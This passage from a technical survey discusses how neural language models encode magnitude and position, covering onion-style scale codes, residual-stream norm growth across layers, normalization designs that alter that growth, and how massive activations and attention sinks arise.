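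Without that number, some sequences become indistinguishable. "A" is stored as 1·A and "A A" as 1.5·A, and normalization makes them identical. The same happens whenever a whole sequence repeats. "A B" is stored as A + 0.5B, and "A B A B" as 1.25A + 0.625B, which is the same vector multiplied by 1.25. A network could avoid these collisions by storing the number of items, or a fixed reference value, in another coordinate.

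The peeling decoder that Csordás and colleagues built contains a LayerNorm, which does no harm. At each step, a small classifier multiplies the state by a matrix, normalizes the result and identifies the token stored at the largest scale, which requires only the tokens' relative scales. The decoder then subtracts that token, at the scale for its position, from the original state, which it never normalizes. Csordás and colleagues report that the LayerNorm was not strictly necessary but made training much faster. This is probably because the state gets very small after several subtractions, and normalization brings it back to a size the classifier can handle.

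A pre-norm transformer similarly reads from a normalized copy of the residual stream but stores information in the unnormalized stream. In principle, one block could identify the largest item and subtract a fixed amount, and the next block could then read the second item. But decoding nine items this way in a single pass would take a long chain of blocks.

### A network trained on English words

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) looked for the same code in a network trained on less artificial data than random symbols. The network was trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, spelled out as phonemes (speech sounds). It had 128 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which are an older relative of the GRU.

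Momeni and colleagues measured how much the state changed as each phoneme arrived. The change was largest for the first phoneme and shrank with position, as the onion account predicts. But the account also requires a phoneme to keep the same direction at every position, and the measured directions were similar at neighbouring positions but close to perpendicular at distant ones. The researchers therefore proposed a spiral code, in which each phoneme's vector shrinks and rotates with position.

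They compared the onion and spiral formulas by using each to replace one phoneme in the stored word. When the edit turned a real word into a made-up one, the onion formula succeeded 63% of the time and the spiral formula 72%. When it turned a made-up word into a real one, they succeeded 90% and 93% of the time. Edits that assumed a separate set of directions for each position never succeeded more than 23% of the time. The spiral formula's advantage came mostly from the fourth position onward, where the scales are so small that they barely differ. The spiral formula has fewer parameters than the onion formula, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its advantage.

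This result extends the finding to another type of recurrent unit and to natural words, although it comes from a single trained network. It also suggests that the code isn't based on magnitude alone. Rotation changes a vector's direction, so the part of the position signal carried by rotation would pass through a normalization layer.

### The search for scale codes in transformers

Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suspect that similar codes could arise in them, because a large language model has to represent an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream. But a transformer has less need to pack a sequence into one vector, since attention can go back to the vector of each earlier token. Peeling also suits only sequences that the network reads in a fixed order, and a language model often needs a particular item from the middle of its context.

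Some work has looked for a simpler code than the onion, in which a vector's length indicates its token's position. A transformer whose tokens attend only to earlier ones can learn tasks that depend on order even without any position signal in its input. One proposed explanation is that later tokens average over more predecessors and so have shorter vectors. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, tested this in six-layer models on four tasks, including addition and reversing digits. They scored how consistently the vectors' lengths followed token order, with 0.5 as chance. In the last layer, the score was about 0.98 before training but between 0.43 and 0.85 after it. A score based on the angles between vectors stayed well above chance after training, at 0.76 to 0.85. Training seems to weaken the length code,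 which is present by default.

A transformer that has to compress a sequence into one vector is a closer parallel to the GRU experiments. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, built one by giving the output half of the model access only to the vector at the first input position. They trained it to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. Then they replaced its stored vectors with the output of a formula that multiplies a vector for each letter by a vector for its position, adds up the products and applies a linear map. On each task, the model still gave the right output at least 97% of the time on average. The same kind of formula fitted the vectors that seven large language models use to represent lists and sentences.

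This result is compatible with a scale code but does not establish one. The formula becomes an onion representation if the position vectors are the numbers 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and an ordinary linear code if they point in independent directions. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit does not show which member of this broad family a model uses.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that three language models locate facts in a list by order of mention, using internal "addresses" that form a chain with shorter and shorter links. Steering a model to a chosen fact worked most often for the first fact (82% to 95% in Qwen) and less often toward the middle of the list. The shrinking links partly resemble the decaying scales of the GRUs. But the addresses are averages over many people and facts, so they describe position separately from content, whereas an onion representation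 marks position only through the size of the content's vector.

Another approach is to build peeling into the analysis tool. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation vector down into a few features from a large learned dictionary, and the usual kind finds them all in one linear step. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that picks the best-matching feature, subtracts it and repeats. On four pretrained vision models, it reconstructed activations more accurately than standard versions with the same number of features. Costa and colleagues treat this as indirect evidence that the models contain features a linear step cannot reach, though those features may not be stacked by scale. The method also subtracts a feature's whole component at once, so for A B A it would return 1.25A and 0.5B without separating the two As.

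*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence for and against the idea that networks represent features as directions. It counts the onion representation as a counterexample to the strong version, which holds that every feature is a direction, and lists it only for GRUs. The non-linear codes listed for language models have other shapes, such as circles for days of the week and spirals for numbers. The onion representation's absence from the transformer entries is weak evidence that transformers lack it, because many of the cited studies use linear representation as a working assumption.

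## How residual norms grow with depth

A scale code in a transformer would face a problem that the GRUs did not have, because the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer in most trained models. A magnitude written in an early layer therefore makes up a shrinking share of what later blocks read. The share left at the end depends on how fast the norm grows.

### Measurements in trained models

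In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, the norm of the residual stream at ordinary tokens grows steadily between layers 5 and 41, by about 4.5% per layer. This figure comes from dozens of short prompts, most of which GPT-4 wrote to resemble GPT-2's training text. In several other open models, the norm also grows exponentially over long stretches of layers. In GPT-2 small it grows faster than exponentially, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI it falls across part of the network.

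Many papers report variance instead of norm. If a vector's coordinates average zero, as they nearly do in trained language models, their variance is the squared norm divided by the number of coordinates. So when the norm grows by 4.5%, the variance grows by 9.2%.

The GPT-2 XL average leaves out the first token, where the norm jumps instead of growing steadily. Including that token can let it dominate the average. Suppose 99 tokens have a norm of 50 and the first has a norm of 2,600, about the size of the largest massive activation in Llama 2 7B. The average squared norm is then 28 times that of an ordinary token. *LayerRoPE* excludes the first position from its variance measurements for this reason, but a study that averages over all tokens may mix the first token's jump with the steady growth of the others.

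The residual stream also grows rapidly in Llama 3.1 70B, a newer and much larger model, but the contributions of its blocks do not grow as fast. In their study of how models use depth, Csordás and colleagues ran ten grade-school maths problems through the model and divided the length of each layer's contribution by the length of the stream it was added to. This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

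### Independent additions and the shape of the curve

Some growth would occur even if the blocks wrote random vectors. Adding an update u to a stream h gives

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖²

In thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost perpendicular, so their dot product averages out to zero and the expected squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared lengths. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that L independent contributions of length 1 add up to a vector with an expected squared norm of L. The variance then grows linearly with depth, and the norm grows as √L.

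An untrained pre-norm model nearly meets these conditions. Its random weights have the same scale in every layer, and each block receives an input of standard length, so the blocks' outputs have similar lengths. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracked a pre-norm model with 1.5 billion parameters from initialization through its first 6.3 billion training tokens. The variance grew roughly linearly with depth at first, and the growth became exponential during training.

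The total growth in a trained model would not reveal this change. Over 48 layers, growth of 4.5% per layer multiplies the norm by 8.3. Adding 48 independent vectors to a starting vector of the same length multiplies it by √49, which is 7. Only the path between the two ends separates them:

| Layers passed | Norm with 4.5% growth per layer | Norm with equal independent additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
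| 12 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 24 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 36 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 48 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

If the additions were independent and equal in size, the first would lengthen the residual vector by 41% and the last by only 1%. In GPT-2 XL, the norm grows by nearly the same percentage per layer for 36 layers, so such additions cannot account for its growth.

### Updates that point along the stream

An update of a given length lengthens the residual stream more the closer it is to the stream's direction. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, an update must be about 30% as long as the stream if it is perpendicular, but only 4.5% as long if it points in the same direction. In GPT-2 XL, the block outputs are too short to produce the observed growth if they are perpendicular to the stream, so they must be partly aligned with it.

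Each block computes its output from the residual stream, so we can expect the output to align somewhat with the stream. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that this alignment is strongest early in training, when many blocks write in roughly the direction of the original embedding.

Alignment between the updates and the residual stream cannot by itself make the norm grow exponentially. If every update has length 1 and points in the same direction as the stream, the norm grows only linearly. Exponential growth over many layers requires the updates to get longer.

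The alignment between each layer's contribution and the residual stream also varies with depth. Csordás and colleagues measured it as cosine similarity in Llama 3.1 70B. It was near zero at the first layer, then mostly positive for a short stretch. Through the rest of the first half it was mostly negative, which suggests that those layers tend to erase what is already in the stream. It turned positive again near the middle, at about the depth where the relative contributions drop. The measure is crude because a layer that erases one feature while writing another gets a single score for both.

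An update that partly erases the stream can still lengthen it. Suppose the stream has length 100 and the update has length 20, with a cosine of −0.05 between them. The middle term of the formula subtracts 200 from the squared norm and the last term adds 400, so the norm rises to about 101. At a cosine of −0.1, the two terms cancel. The negative scores in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B are therefore compatible with norm growth there.

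### Where the longer updates come from

In GPT-2 XL, attention and feed-forward outputs grow at about the same rate as the residual stream, although attention outputs grow more slowly from around layer 30. Normalization gives every block's input the same length before the gain is applied, so the larger outputs come from either the later weights or the direction of the input. For example, an input that combines many features might activate more neurons than an input of the same length with only one.

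The weights seem to account for much of the growth. In the attention blocks, the combined value and output matrices grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. The feed-forward blocks' outputs grow with depth even when the inputs are random vectors of fixed length, and between layers 30 and 43 they grow at the same rate as with real text.

It is unclear what accounts for the rest of the growth. No single feed-forward weight matrix grows at the rate needed to explain it. The share of active neurons does rise from about layer 5 to layer 20, for both random and real inputs. But random inputs activate about four times as many neurons as real inputs do, so they are a poor substitute for text.

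The gains are another possible source of large outputs. Most developers train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Csordás and colleagues point out that this discourages later layers from growing their weights to match the stream. But developers often exempt the gains from weight decay, and Franke and colleagues think the gains probably cause the large outputs in their own models.

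*LayerRoPE* reports evidence that fits this account. In Llama 2 7B, the gains on the inputs to the feed-forward blocks rise almost steadily with depth, and about 99% of the coordinates in the heads examined follow a common curve. Similar patterns appear in most of the 16 models studied, but not in Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3.5 or Gemma 7B. The gains on the inputs to the attention blocks show no clear trend in pre-norm models.

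The same paper interprets the pattern as a code for depth, which the network uses to mark each layer's position. The measurements don't establish this. Every layer already has its own weights, so it doesn't need a signal of its position, and gains would also rise with depth if later blocks needed larger outputs.

### Why training would favour longer updates

A block changes the residual stream more when its output is larger. Franke and colleagues note that after L contributions of length 1, a block needs an output of length about √L to overwrite the result, or about 7 after 49 contributions. If changing the representation in late blocks lowers the loss, training will increase the size of their outputs, and the blocks after them will then need even larger outputs to have the same effect.

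This explanation fits GPT-2 XL and the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, where each block's relative contribution stays fairly steady, but it fits the second half of Llama 3.1 70B less well. Weight decay may limit the size of the outputs from those later blocks, or large changes may not be useful there.

A related explanation is that it is easier to outweigh an old feature with larger ones than to cancel it. To delete a feature, a block has to write its exact opposite, but the block's input is normalized, which removes information about the feature's true length. Suppose the stream is usually 100 long and contains an unwanted feature of length 5. A block can learn to write −5 whenever that feature makes up 5% of its input. At a token where the stream points the same way but is 130 long, the feature's length is 6.5, so 1.5 is left over. At a token where the stream is 70 long, the block overshoots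 and leaves −1.5. Writing new features at a larger scale avoids this problem, because it shrinks the old feature's share of the stream without requiring its exact length.

Figliolia and Millidge measured how much the norms of vectors vary when their direction is roughly fixed. They trained five pre-norm models with 18 to 40 layers and sorted the vectors at each layer into 32,000 clusters by direction. Within a cluster, the 10th percentile of the norm was on average 19% to 28% below the cluster's mean, and the 90th percentile was 21% to 30% above it. Vectors in a cluster do not all point in exactly the same direction, so norms may vary less when direction is exactly fixed. Even so, a block could not cancel features precisely if its estimate of the norm were off by that much.

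A vector's direction does not determine its length, so the length could hold additional information. However, the variation in length may just be noise.

Padding tokens in GPT-2 XL offer a little support for the cancellation account. Their vectors barely depend on the text, so a block could learn their lengths and cancel old content accurately, and their norms do depart from the usual exponential curve. But the negative cosines in Llama 3.1 70B suggest that a large model erases a good deal at ordinary tokens, so cancellation may be common even if it is imprecise. No experiment has yet separated the cancellation account from the simpler explanation that late blocks need larger outputs, and both could be true.

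### What growth does to a stored magnitude

Suppose a block writes a signal of length 5 into a stream of length 100, and no later block changes that signal. At first the signal is 5% of the stream's length. If the stream grows by 5% per layer, its length reaches 432 after 30 layers, and the signal is then about 1.2% of it. In a model with 4,096 coordinates and gains of 1, RMSNorm rescales the signal to a length of 3.2 at first and 0.74 after 30 layers.

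If the average growth is predictable, a later block can partly compensate by learning larger weights that multiply the signal by 4.3. But it cannot correct for differences in stream length between tokens. If one token's stream is 25% longer than usual, a signal of 5 looks like a signal of 4. Any later content that isn't perpendicular to the reading direction adds further error, which the larger weights also amplify.

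Blocks have to keep rewriting the signal to hold it at 5%, and after 30 layers its length is about 21.6. The positive cosines in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B show that layers there tend to reinforce what the stream already contains, but not which features they reinforce.

As the residual norm grows, a stacked code would make up a smaller share of the vector. The ratios between its items would stay the same, but the smallest items, which are tiny to begin with, would become even harder to read.

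Information stored in a vector's length also fades with depth. Suppose two tokens have vectors that point the same way, with lengths of 100 and 200, and later blocks add the same perpendicular vector of length 400 to both. The lengths become about 412 and 447, so their ratio falls from 2 to about 1.08.

### Designs that slow the growth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that norm growth makes deep layers nearly useless. They removed one layer at a time from trained models and tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects. In the pre-norm models, including Llama 2 and Qwen3, removing a deep layer usually made little difference. In the last third of Llama 2 13B, the vectors at neighbouring layers pointed in almost the same direction. By contrast, BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, depended most on its deep layers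 in a question-answering test.

The derivative of a block approaches the identity matrix as the norm of the residual stream grows, because the normalization Jacobian contains a factor of 1/r. The block then passes its input on almost unchanged. Assuming independent Gaussian activations and weights, Sun, Song and colleagues proved that the variance of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. At the exponential limit, the bound on the gradient through the whole stack stops rising as layers are added. They take this to mean that very deep layers do almost nothing.

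*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found a similar association in models of different depths. Deeper models had higher variance in the last layer, and their layers were less effective and more redundant. Because variance and redundancy both increased with depth, this doesn't establish that the variance caused the redundancy.

A layer can matter even when its relative contribution is small. Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers in Llama 3.1 70B and found that late layers affected the next-token prediction at the current position about as much as early ones did. The late layers had little influence on the layers after them or on predictions at later positions. The second half of the network seems to refine the current prediction, which may not require large updates.

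#### LayerNorm Scaling

Sun, Song and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the output of each normalization in layer l by 1/√l. Layer 4 therefore receives its normalized input at half size, and layer 16 at a quarter. Smaller inputs lead to smaller outputs, so the proven upper limit on the residual stream's variance grows as about L^1.5, where L is the number of layers, instead of exponentially. In models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens, the method gave a lower loss than standard pre-norm.

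It is less clear why the rule helps, because it shrinks the updates it is supposed to strengthen. Suppose each block of an untrained model writes an independent vector whose length is proportional to the length of its input, with one addition per layer. In ordinary pre-norm, the 24th update is about 20% as long as the stream. LayerNorm Scaling shortens the stream but shortens the update even more, so the ratio falls to about 9%.

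Training can partly undo the rule's effect by raising the gains. *LayerRoPE* found this in a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters. The rule alone would have reduced the last layer's input to 0.20 of the first layer's, but after training, the combined effect of the rule and the gains at the attention inputs never fell below about 0.75.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested LayerNorm Scaling in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The method did not improve on the baseline in any of three measures of how much a model uses its later layers. Disturbing the later layers had smaller effects than in the baseline, which suggests that the method moves computation toward the early layers. LayerNorm Scaling may therefore lower the loss for a reason other than the one proposed.

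*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) replaces the normalization layer with a bounded function and proves that, under suitable settings, the variance stays below that of LayerNorm Scaling.

#### Normalizing the output as well

Peri-norm, the arrangement in Gemma 3, normalizes both the input and the output of each block:

h′ = h + Norm(F(Norm(h)))

If the normalized outputs have a roughly constant variance and are independent of the stream, each one adds about the same variance, so the stream's variance grows linearly with depth. Kim and colleagues trained pre-norm and peri-norm models of three sizes on 30 billion tokens, with five random seeds for each, and peri-norm did better at every size.

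| Parameters, excluding embeddings | Pre-norm loss | Peri-norm loss | Pre-norm benchmark average | Peri-norm benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 3.43 | 3.34 | 49.7 | 51.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.29 | 3.18 | 53.7 | 56.6 |
| 3.2 billion | 3.20 | 3.11 | 56.7 | 58.6 |

Peri-norm also had fewer gradient spikes. Kim and colleagues proved that in pre-norm, a very large activation inside a feed-forward block produces an equally large gradient for the block's last matrix. In peri-norm, the second normalization layer divides that gradient by the size of the block's output. Peri-norm's benefit could therefore come from steadier gradients rather than from a smaller residual-stream norm.

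The output gains in peri-norm came to vary with depth during training. When Kim and colleagues fixed them all at 1, most of the improvement in loss remained, but the deeper blocks contributed less relative to the stream. Limiting growth was not enough to keep the late blocks influential; they also had to be able to produce larger outputs.

#### Keeping length and direction apart

Franke and colleagues bound the norms of both the weights and the activations, using mostly fixed scaling factors in place of normalization layers. The norm of the residual stream stays much flatter across depth in their design than in a standard model of 0.5 billion parameters. Their design also converged up to 40% faster than a standard model with normalized queries and keys. But bounding the weights changes training in many ways, and Franke and colleagues also attribute the speedup to inputs of a consistent size,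 which make it easier to find one learning rate that suits the whole network.

Figliolia and Millidge's norm-agnostic network separates the two parts of the stream explicitly. Blocks read and change only a direction vector, and a separate number keeps track of the length. At each block, the network

- removes the part of the block's output that points along the stream
- rescales what is left to a standard length
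- multiplies it by a learned limit α and a gate m between 0 and 1, which depends on the direction of the stream.

The update is then perpendicular to the stream and αm times as long as the stream, whatever the stream's length. It turns the stream by arctan(αm) and lengthens it by a factor of √(1 + α²m²). A simpler version, which multiplied each output by the stream's length, was unstable because the outputs were so closely aligned with the stream early in training that the growth compounded from layer to layer.

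In this design, the vector's final length multiplies the scores for the next token, so a longer vector gives a more confident prediction. An ordinary pre-norm model discards that length at the final normalization layer.

Figliolia and Millidge trained models with 18 to 40 layers on 50 billion tokens. Each model had 900 million parameters, with about 150 million active for any one token. At 18 layers, the new design's residual stream had a norm about 120 times smaller than the pre-norm baseline's. The new design had a lower training loss at every depth, and its advantage was much larger in the deep models. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, it raised accuracy from 50.8% to 51.7% at 18 layers and from 51.5% to 53.4% at 40.

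The total angle through which the stream turned also grew almost in proportion to depth, while in the baseline it levelled off. This is better evidence than a lower loss would be that late layers contribute more. But the new design also adds gates and removes aligned updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a smaller residual norm.

### A design that increases the growth

*LayerRoPE* improves models by making the residual stream's norm grow more. It replaces each layer's separate gains with a vector shared across layers, multiplied by a factor proportional to (l + 1)^β, where l is the layer index, starting from zero, and β is learned. It also rotates pairs of coordinates in the gain vector by an angle that depends on depth. Each kind of block has one such vector for its input and another for its output, so the model can separately control how strongly its layers read from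 the stream and write to it.

Both factors initially shrink with depth. During training, the input factor kept shrinking with depth, but the output factor reversed and ended up growing 6- to 25-fold from the first layer to the last. At 1.3 billion parameters, the final variance was 4 times that of pre-norm and 14 times that of LayerNorm Scaling. Adding the method to a peri-norm model raised its variance 94-fold, making the vectors nearly 10 times as long.

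The paper compares the designs at two large sizes. The 1.3-billion-parameter models were trained on 107 billion tokens, with a learning rate chosen separately for each method. The 6.7-billion-parameter models were trained on only 11.7 billion tokens, with the same learning rate for every method. LAMBADA is a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

| Design | Average accuracy at 1.3B (%) | LAMBADA perplexity at 1.3B | Loss at 6.7B |
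|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 48.0 | 21.0 | 2.545 |
| Peri-norm | 51.6 | 15.7 | 2.514 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 50.9 | 16.7 | 2.464 |
| LayerRoPE | 52.6 | 14.0 | 2.377 |

The table supports the earlier findings that peri-norm and LayerNorm Scaling improve on pre-norm. The design with the most growth ranks first. In a separate test with very narrow models, LayerRoPE kept improving over almost the whole range from 48 to 512 layers. Peri-norm and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even with the learning rate tuned at each depth.

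Norm growth can be more extreme in looped models, which run the same layers several times. In one with 770 million parameters, the norm of the looped state reached about a billion with LayerRoPE, compared with about a thousand without it. LayerRoPE still lowered validation perplexity from 12.49 to 12.09.

These comparisons have limits. The main language-model runs used sequences of only 256 tokens and no weight decay, although weight decay is one suspected reason why late blocks in ordinary models fail to keep up. LayerRoPE also tolerates much higher learning rates than the other designs, which may explain some of its advantage.

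### Does growth itself do the harm?

LayerRoPE's results are hard to reconcile with the view that a large residual norm is harmful in itself. The algebra of pre-norm also counts against that view. Multiplying the embeddings and every block's output by 10 makes the residual norm 10 times as large at every depth, and the variance 100 times as large. Apart from the tiny effect of ε, the normalized copies and the predictions stay the same.

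Fast norm growth from layer to layer is not necessarily a bad sign, because late layers can have a weaker effect when growth is slower. If every layer writes a perpendicular update 30% as long as the residual stream, the norm grows exponentially, at about 4.4% per layer, and every layer turns the vector by about 17 degrees. If every layer instead writes an update of the same fixed length, the variance grows only linearly, but each update turns the vector less than the one before, and the 48th turns it by about 8 degrees.

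The argument that deep layers approach the identity therefore holds only if the blocks' outputs do not grow along with the stream. In GPT-2 XL they mostly do grow, but in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B they do not. This mismatch between the length of the stream and the size of late blocks' outputs is a better candidate for the cause of harm than the stream's growth alone. Norm-agnostic networks remove the mismatch by tying each update to the stream's current length, and LayerRoPE may reduce it by allowing larger outputs from late blocks. LayerNorm Scaling fits this explanation less well because it lowers the loss without clearly making late layers more influential, and its benefit may come through the gradients.

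LayerRoPE makes stored magnitudes fade more. Its late layers write at 6 to 25 times the scale of the first, so an early signal of fixed length soon becomes a very small part of the stream. The models still predict text better, so they probably either rewrite the magnitudes they need or store little that depends on an early signal keeping its relative size.

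## Where massive activations come from and how they produce attention sinks

The residual norm grows steadily at ordinary tokens. At the first token, and at a few others in some models, it jumps within one or two layers and then hardly changes until near the end of the network. Nearly all of the jump comes from massive activations in a handful of coordinates. Researchers have traced how trained models produce these values and what later blocks do with them, and found that they store very little information even though they are the largest in the transformer.

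### Fixed places and nearly fixed values

Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in every family of language models they examined closely, including Llama, Mistral, Falcon and GPT-2. The activations appear at coordinates that differ between models but stay the same for all inputs to one model. The kinds of token they appear on vary more.

| Model | Coordinates | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude | Tokens |
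|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1415, 2533 | 2,622 | 0.2 | First token; first full stop or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 2100, 4743 | 1,264 | 0.4 | First token only |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2070, 3398 | 7,100 | 0.3 | First token, punctuation, words such as "and" and "of" |

Across 100 long sequences, the largest massive activation in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the average. In Llama 2 13B, the standard deviation was about 1% of the average. An activation of median size in Llama 2 7B averaged 0.2 with a larger standard deviation of 0.3. Instruction fine-tuning left the positions and values of the massive activations mostly unchanged.

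### Writing, carrying and cancelling

In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explained this pattern by measuring what each of the model's 64 blocks adds to the affected coordinates. Block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2, writes the extreme values. Block 62 cancels them by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The blocks in between add amounts that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the skip path carries the extreme values forward almost unchanged.

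Other models show the same pattern with small differences. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 writes the values, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. In Qwen2.5 7B, two blocks write the values and two cancel them. In Qwen3 14B, the cancelling block is an attention block.

Massive activations are easier to cancel than ordinary features, because a block can learn to subtract a value that is always about the same.

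Some models depart from this life cycle. In Qwen3-4B, the first token develops massive activations again in the last two layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports repeated spikes with plateaus between them in models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which needs less computation because it does not compare every pair of tokens. In these models, the largest activation moves from one token to another more often between layers, and the token that has it is less reliably an attention sink.

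### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

The multiplication inside Llama's feed-forward blocks is what lets them write values in the thousands in one step. Let x be the normalized input. Each intermediate neuron i has two learned vectors, gᵢ and uᵢ, and computes

SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

SiLU is a smooth function that returns almost zero for large negative numbers and almost the number itself for large positive ones. The block then computes each output coordinate as a weighted sum over the neurons.

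Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, SiLU barely changes its inputs at the tokens that develop massive activations. Each neuron therefore computes roughly (gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x). For the neurons that matter here, gᵢ and uᵢ point in almost the same direction, so the product is close to the square of a single projection.

Summing over neurons gives a quadratic form, xᵀSx, for each output coordinate, where S is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights. Such a matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and a multiplier for each, called an eigenvalue. For most output coordinates no eigenvalue stands out. For the coordinates that hold massive activations, one eigenvalue λ is far larger than the rest, so

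output ≈ λ (s · x)²

where s is the matching eigenvector, with length 1. If we fold the gains into the weights, RMSNorm gives x a length of √d, where d is the number of coordinates. The dot product s · x is then √d cos θ, where θ is the angle between x and s, and

output ≈ λ (√d cos θ)² = λ d cos² θ

(The paper's printed version of this last step leaves out the square.)

In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has an average cos² θ of 1/4,096, so the output is about λ. An input at 60 degrees to s gives 1,024λ, and an input exactly along s gives 4,096λ. The same weights therefore produce a small output for most tokens and a very large one for a token whose vector lies near s. Because normalization fixes the length of x, no input can produce more than λd.

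All the affected coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction s, each with its own eigenvalue λ. This explains why massive activations appear together and why their ratio stays nearly fixed. They share the factor d cos² θ, so only the eigenvalues determine the ratio.

### A correction to the amplifier account

The assumption about SiLU doesn't hold in most models. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, compared SiLU's inputs with its outputs at the first token of random sequences in six models. Only Llama 2 7B came close to meeting the assumption, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the similarity was 0.23.

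Their alternative keeps the quadratic growth but drops the assumption. Suppose one coordinate of the normalized input becomes very large and positive. SiLU then shuts off every neuron whose gate vector gᵢ has a negative weight on that coordinate. In each remaining neuron, both factors grow in proportion to the coordinate, so the output grows with its square. Mao and colleagues found one such trigger coordinate in each of the six models. It has to be large and positive in three of them, and large and negative in the other three.

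In Llama 3.2 1B, the trigger is coordinate 894, which averages 8.8 at the first token. In a typical example, it was between about −0.8 and 1.0 at the other tokens. One neuron accounts for almost all of the block's response to it, and that neuron's output weights are concentrated in the coordinates that hold massive activations.

Mao and colleagues then fed the block random vectors that contained a few large entries. Massive activations appeared when they swapped the largest entry into coordinate 894, but not when they swapped it into either of two other coordinates. A large value in coordinate 894 can therefore trigger the block even when the rest of the vector is random.

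It is less clear whether the large value is necessary. Mao and colleagues also overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured the average share of attention that the first token received in the next layer. The share was 0.89 with the original value of 8.8, stayed near 0.89 for every value tested down to −2.5, including zero, and fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. Because removing the large value did not weaken the sink, the first token's other coordinates probably also help trigger the block.

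The same experiment supports the corrected account over a plain square. A square would be equally large at −25 and +25, but the massive activations were present at +25 and absent at −25, as expected from SiLU, which is close to zero for large negative inputs.

Neither version covers every model. GPT-2 has massive activations too, although its feed-forward blocks do not multiply two sets of numbers together.

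### The part played by the gains

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, attribute more of the effect to RMSNorm. They found that the first token's massive activations in Qwen3-4B emerge in layer 7. In earlier layers, the normalization before the feed-forward block produces vectors of similar length for the first token and the other tokens. In layer 7, it produces a much longer vector for the first token.

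This happens because the gains are unequal, and in layer 7 the first token's vector is concentrated in the coordinates with large gains. The feed-forward block then magnifies the difference. If its output grows with the square of its input, doubling the input quadruples the output.

When Shi and colleagues removed the feed-forward block of layer 7, raised values still appeared in the middle of the network but faded in later layers. When they instead removed the normalization before that block, massive activations persisted at a much smaller size. They conclude that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the values, while RMSNorm sets their scale.

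This is compatible with the amplifier account. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the gains into the matrices that follow, so a large gain appears in their analysis as a large λ or a shift in the trigger direction. The removal test does not isolate the effect of the gains either, because removing RMSNorm also removes the division by the rms.

Shi and colleagues identify one emergence layer in each of ten models, but other measurements do not always agree. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also point to layer 7 for Qwen3 8B, but they find writing blocks in layers 4 and 5 of Qwen2.5 7B, where Shi and colleagues give layer 4. The largest disagreement is over Llama 3.1 8B. Shi and colleagues put its emergence at layer 6, but *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that the first token already has a very large norm and a fixed direction after two layers.

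### Why the first token triggers the amplifier

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is always 1. Its attention output is therefore the same linear map of its own normalized vector in every text. Every later token gets a weighted average over several tokens, which changes with the context. Training can make the fixed map turn the first token's vector toward the trigger direction, whichever token it is.

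Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested how general this is by placing each token in a model's vocabulary in first position. Across seven models, 98.4% to 99.9% of tokens developed massive activations there, but they rarely did in later positions. The tokens that didn't develop them in first position were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their embeddings had barely changed from their random starting values.

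Peng and colleagues offer a reason why the feed-forward blocks can tell an unmixed output from a mixed one. Averaging vectors that point in different directions makes them partly cancel. In their simplified model, every value vector has length 1 and a cosine of α with a common direction. If a token attends to earlier tokens with weights pⱼ, the expected squared length of its attention output is

α² + (1 − α²) · Σ pⱼ²

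For the first token, the sum of squared weights and the expected squared length are both 1. For a token that attends equally to ten tokens, the sum is 0.1. With α = 0.5, its expected squared length is 0.325, which corresponds to a length of about 0.57.

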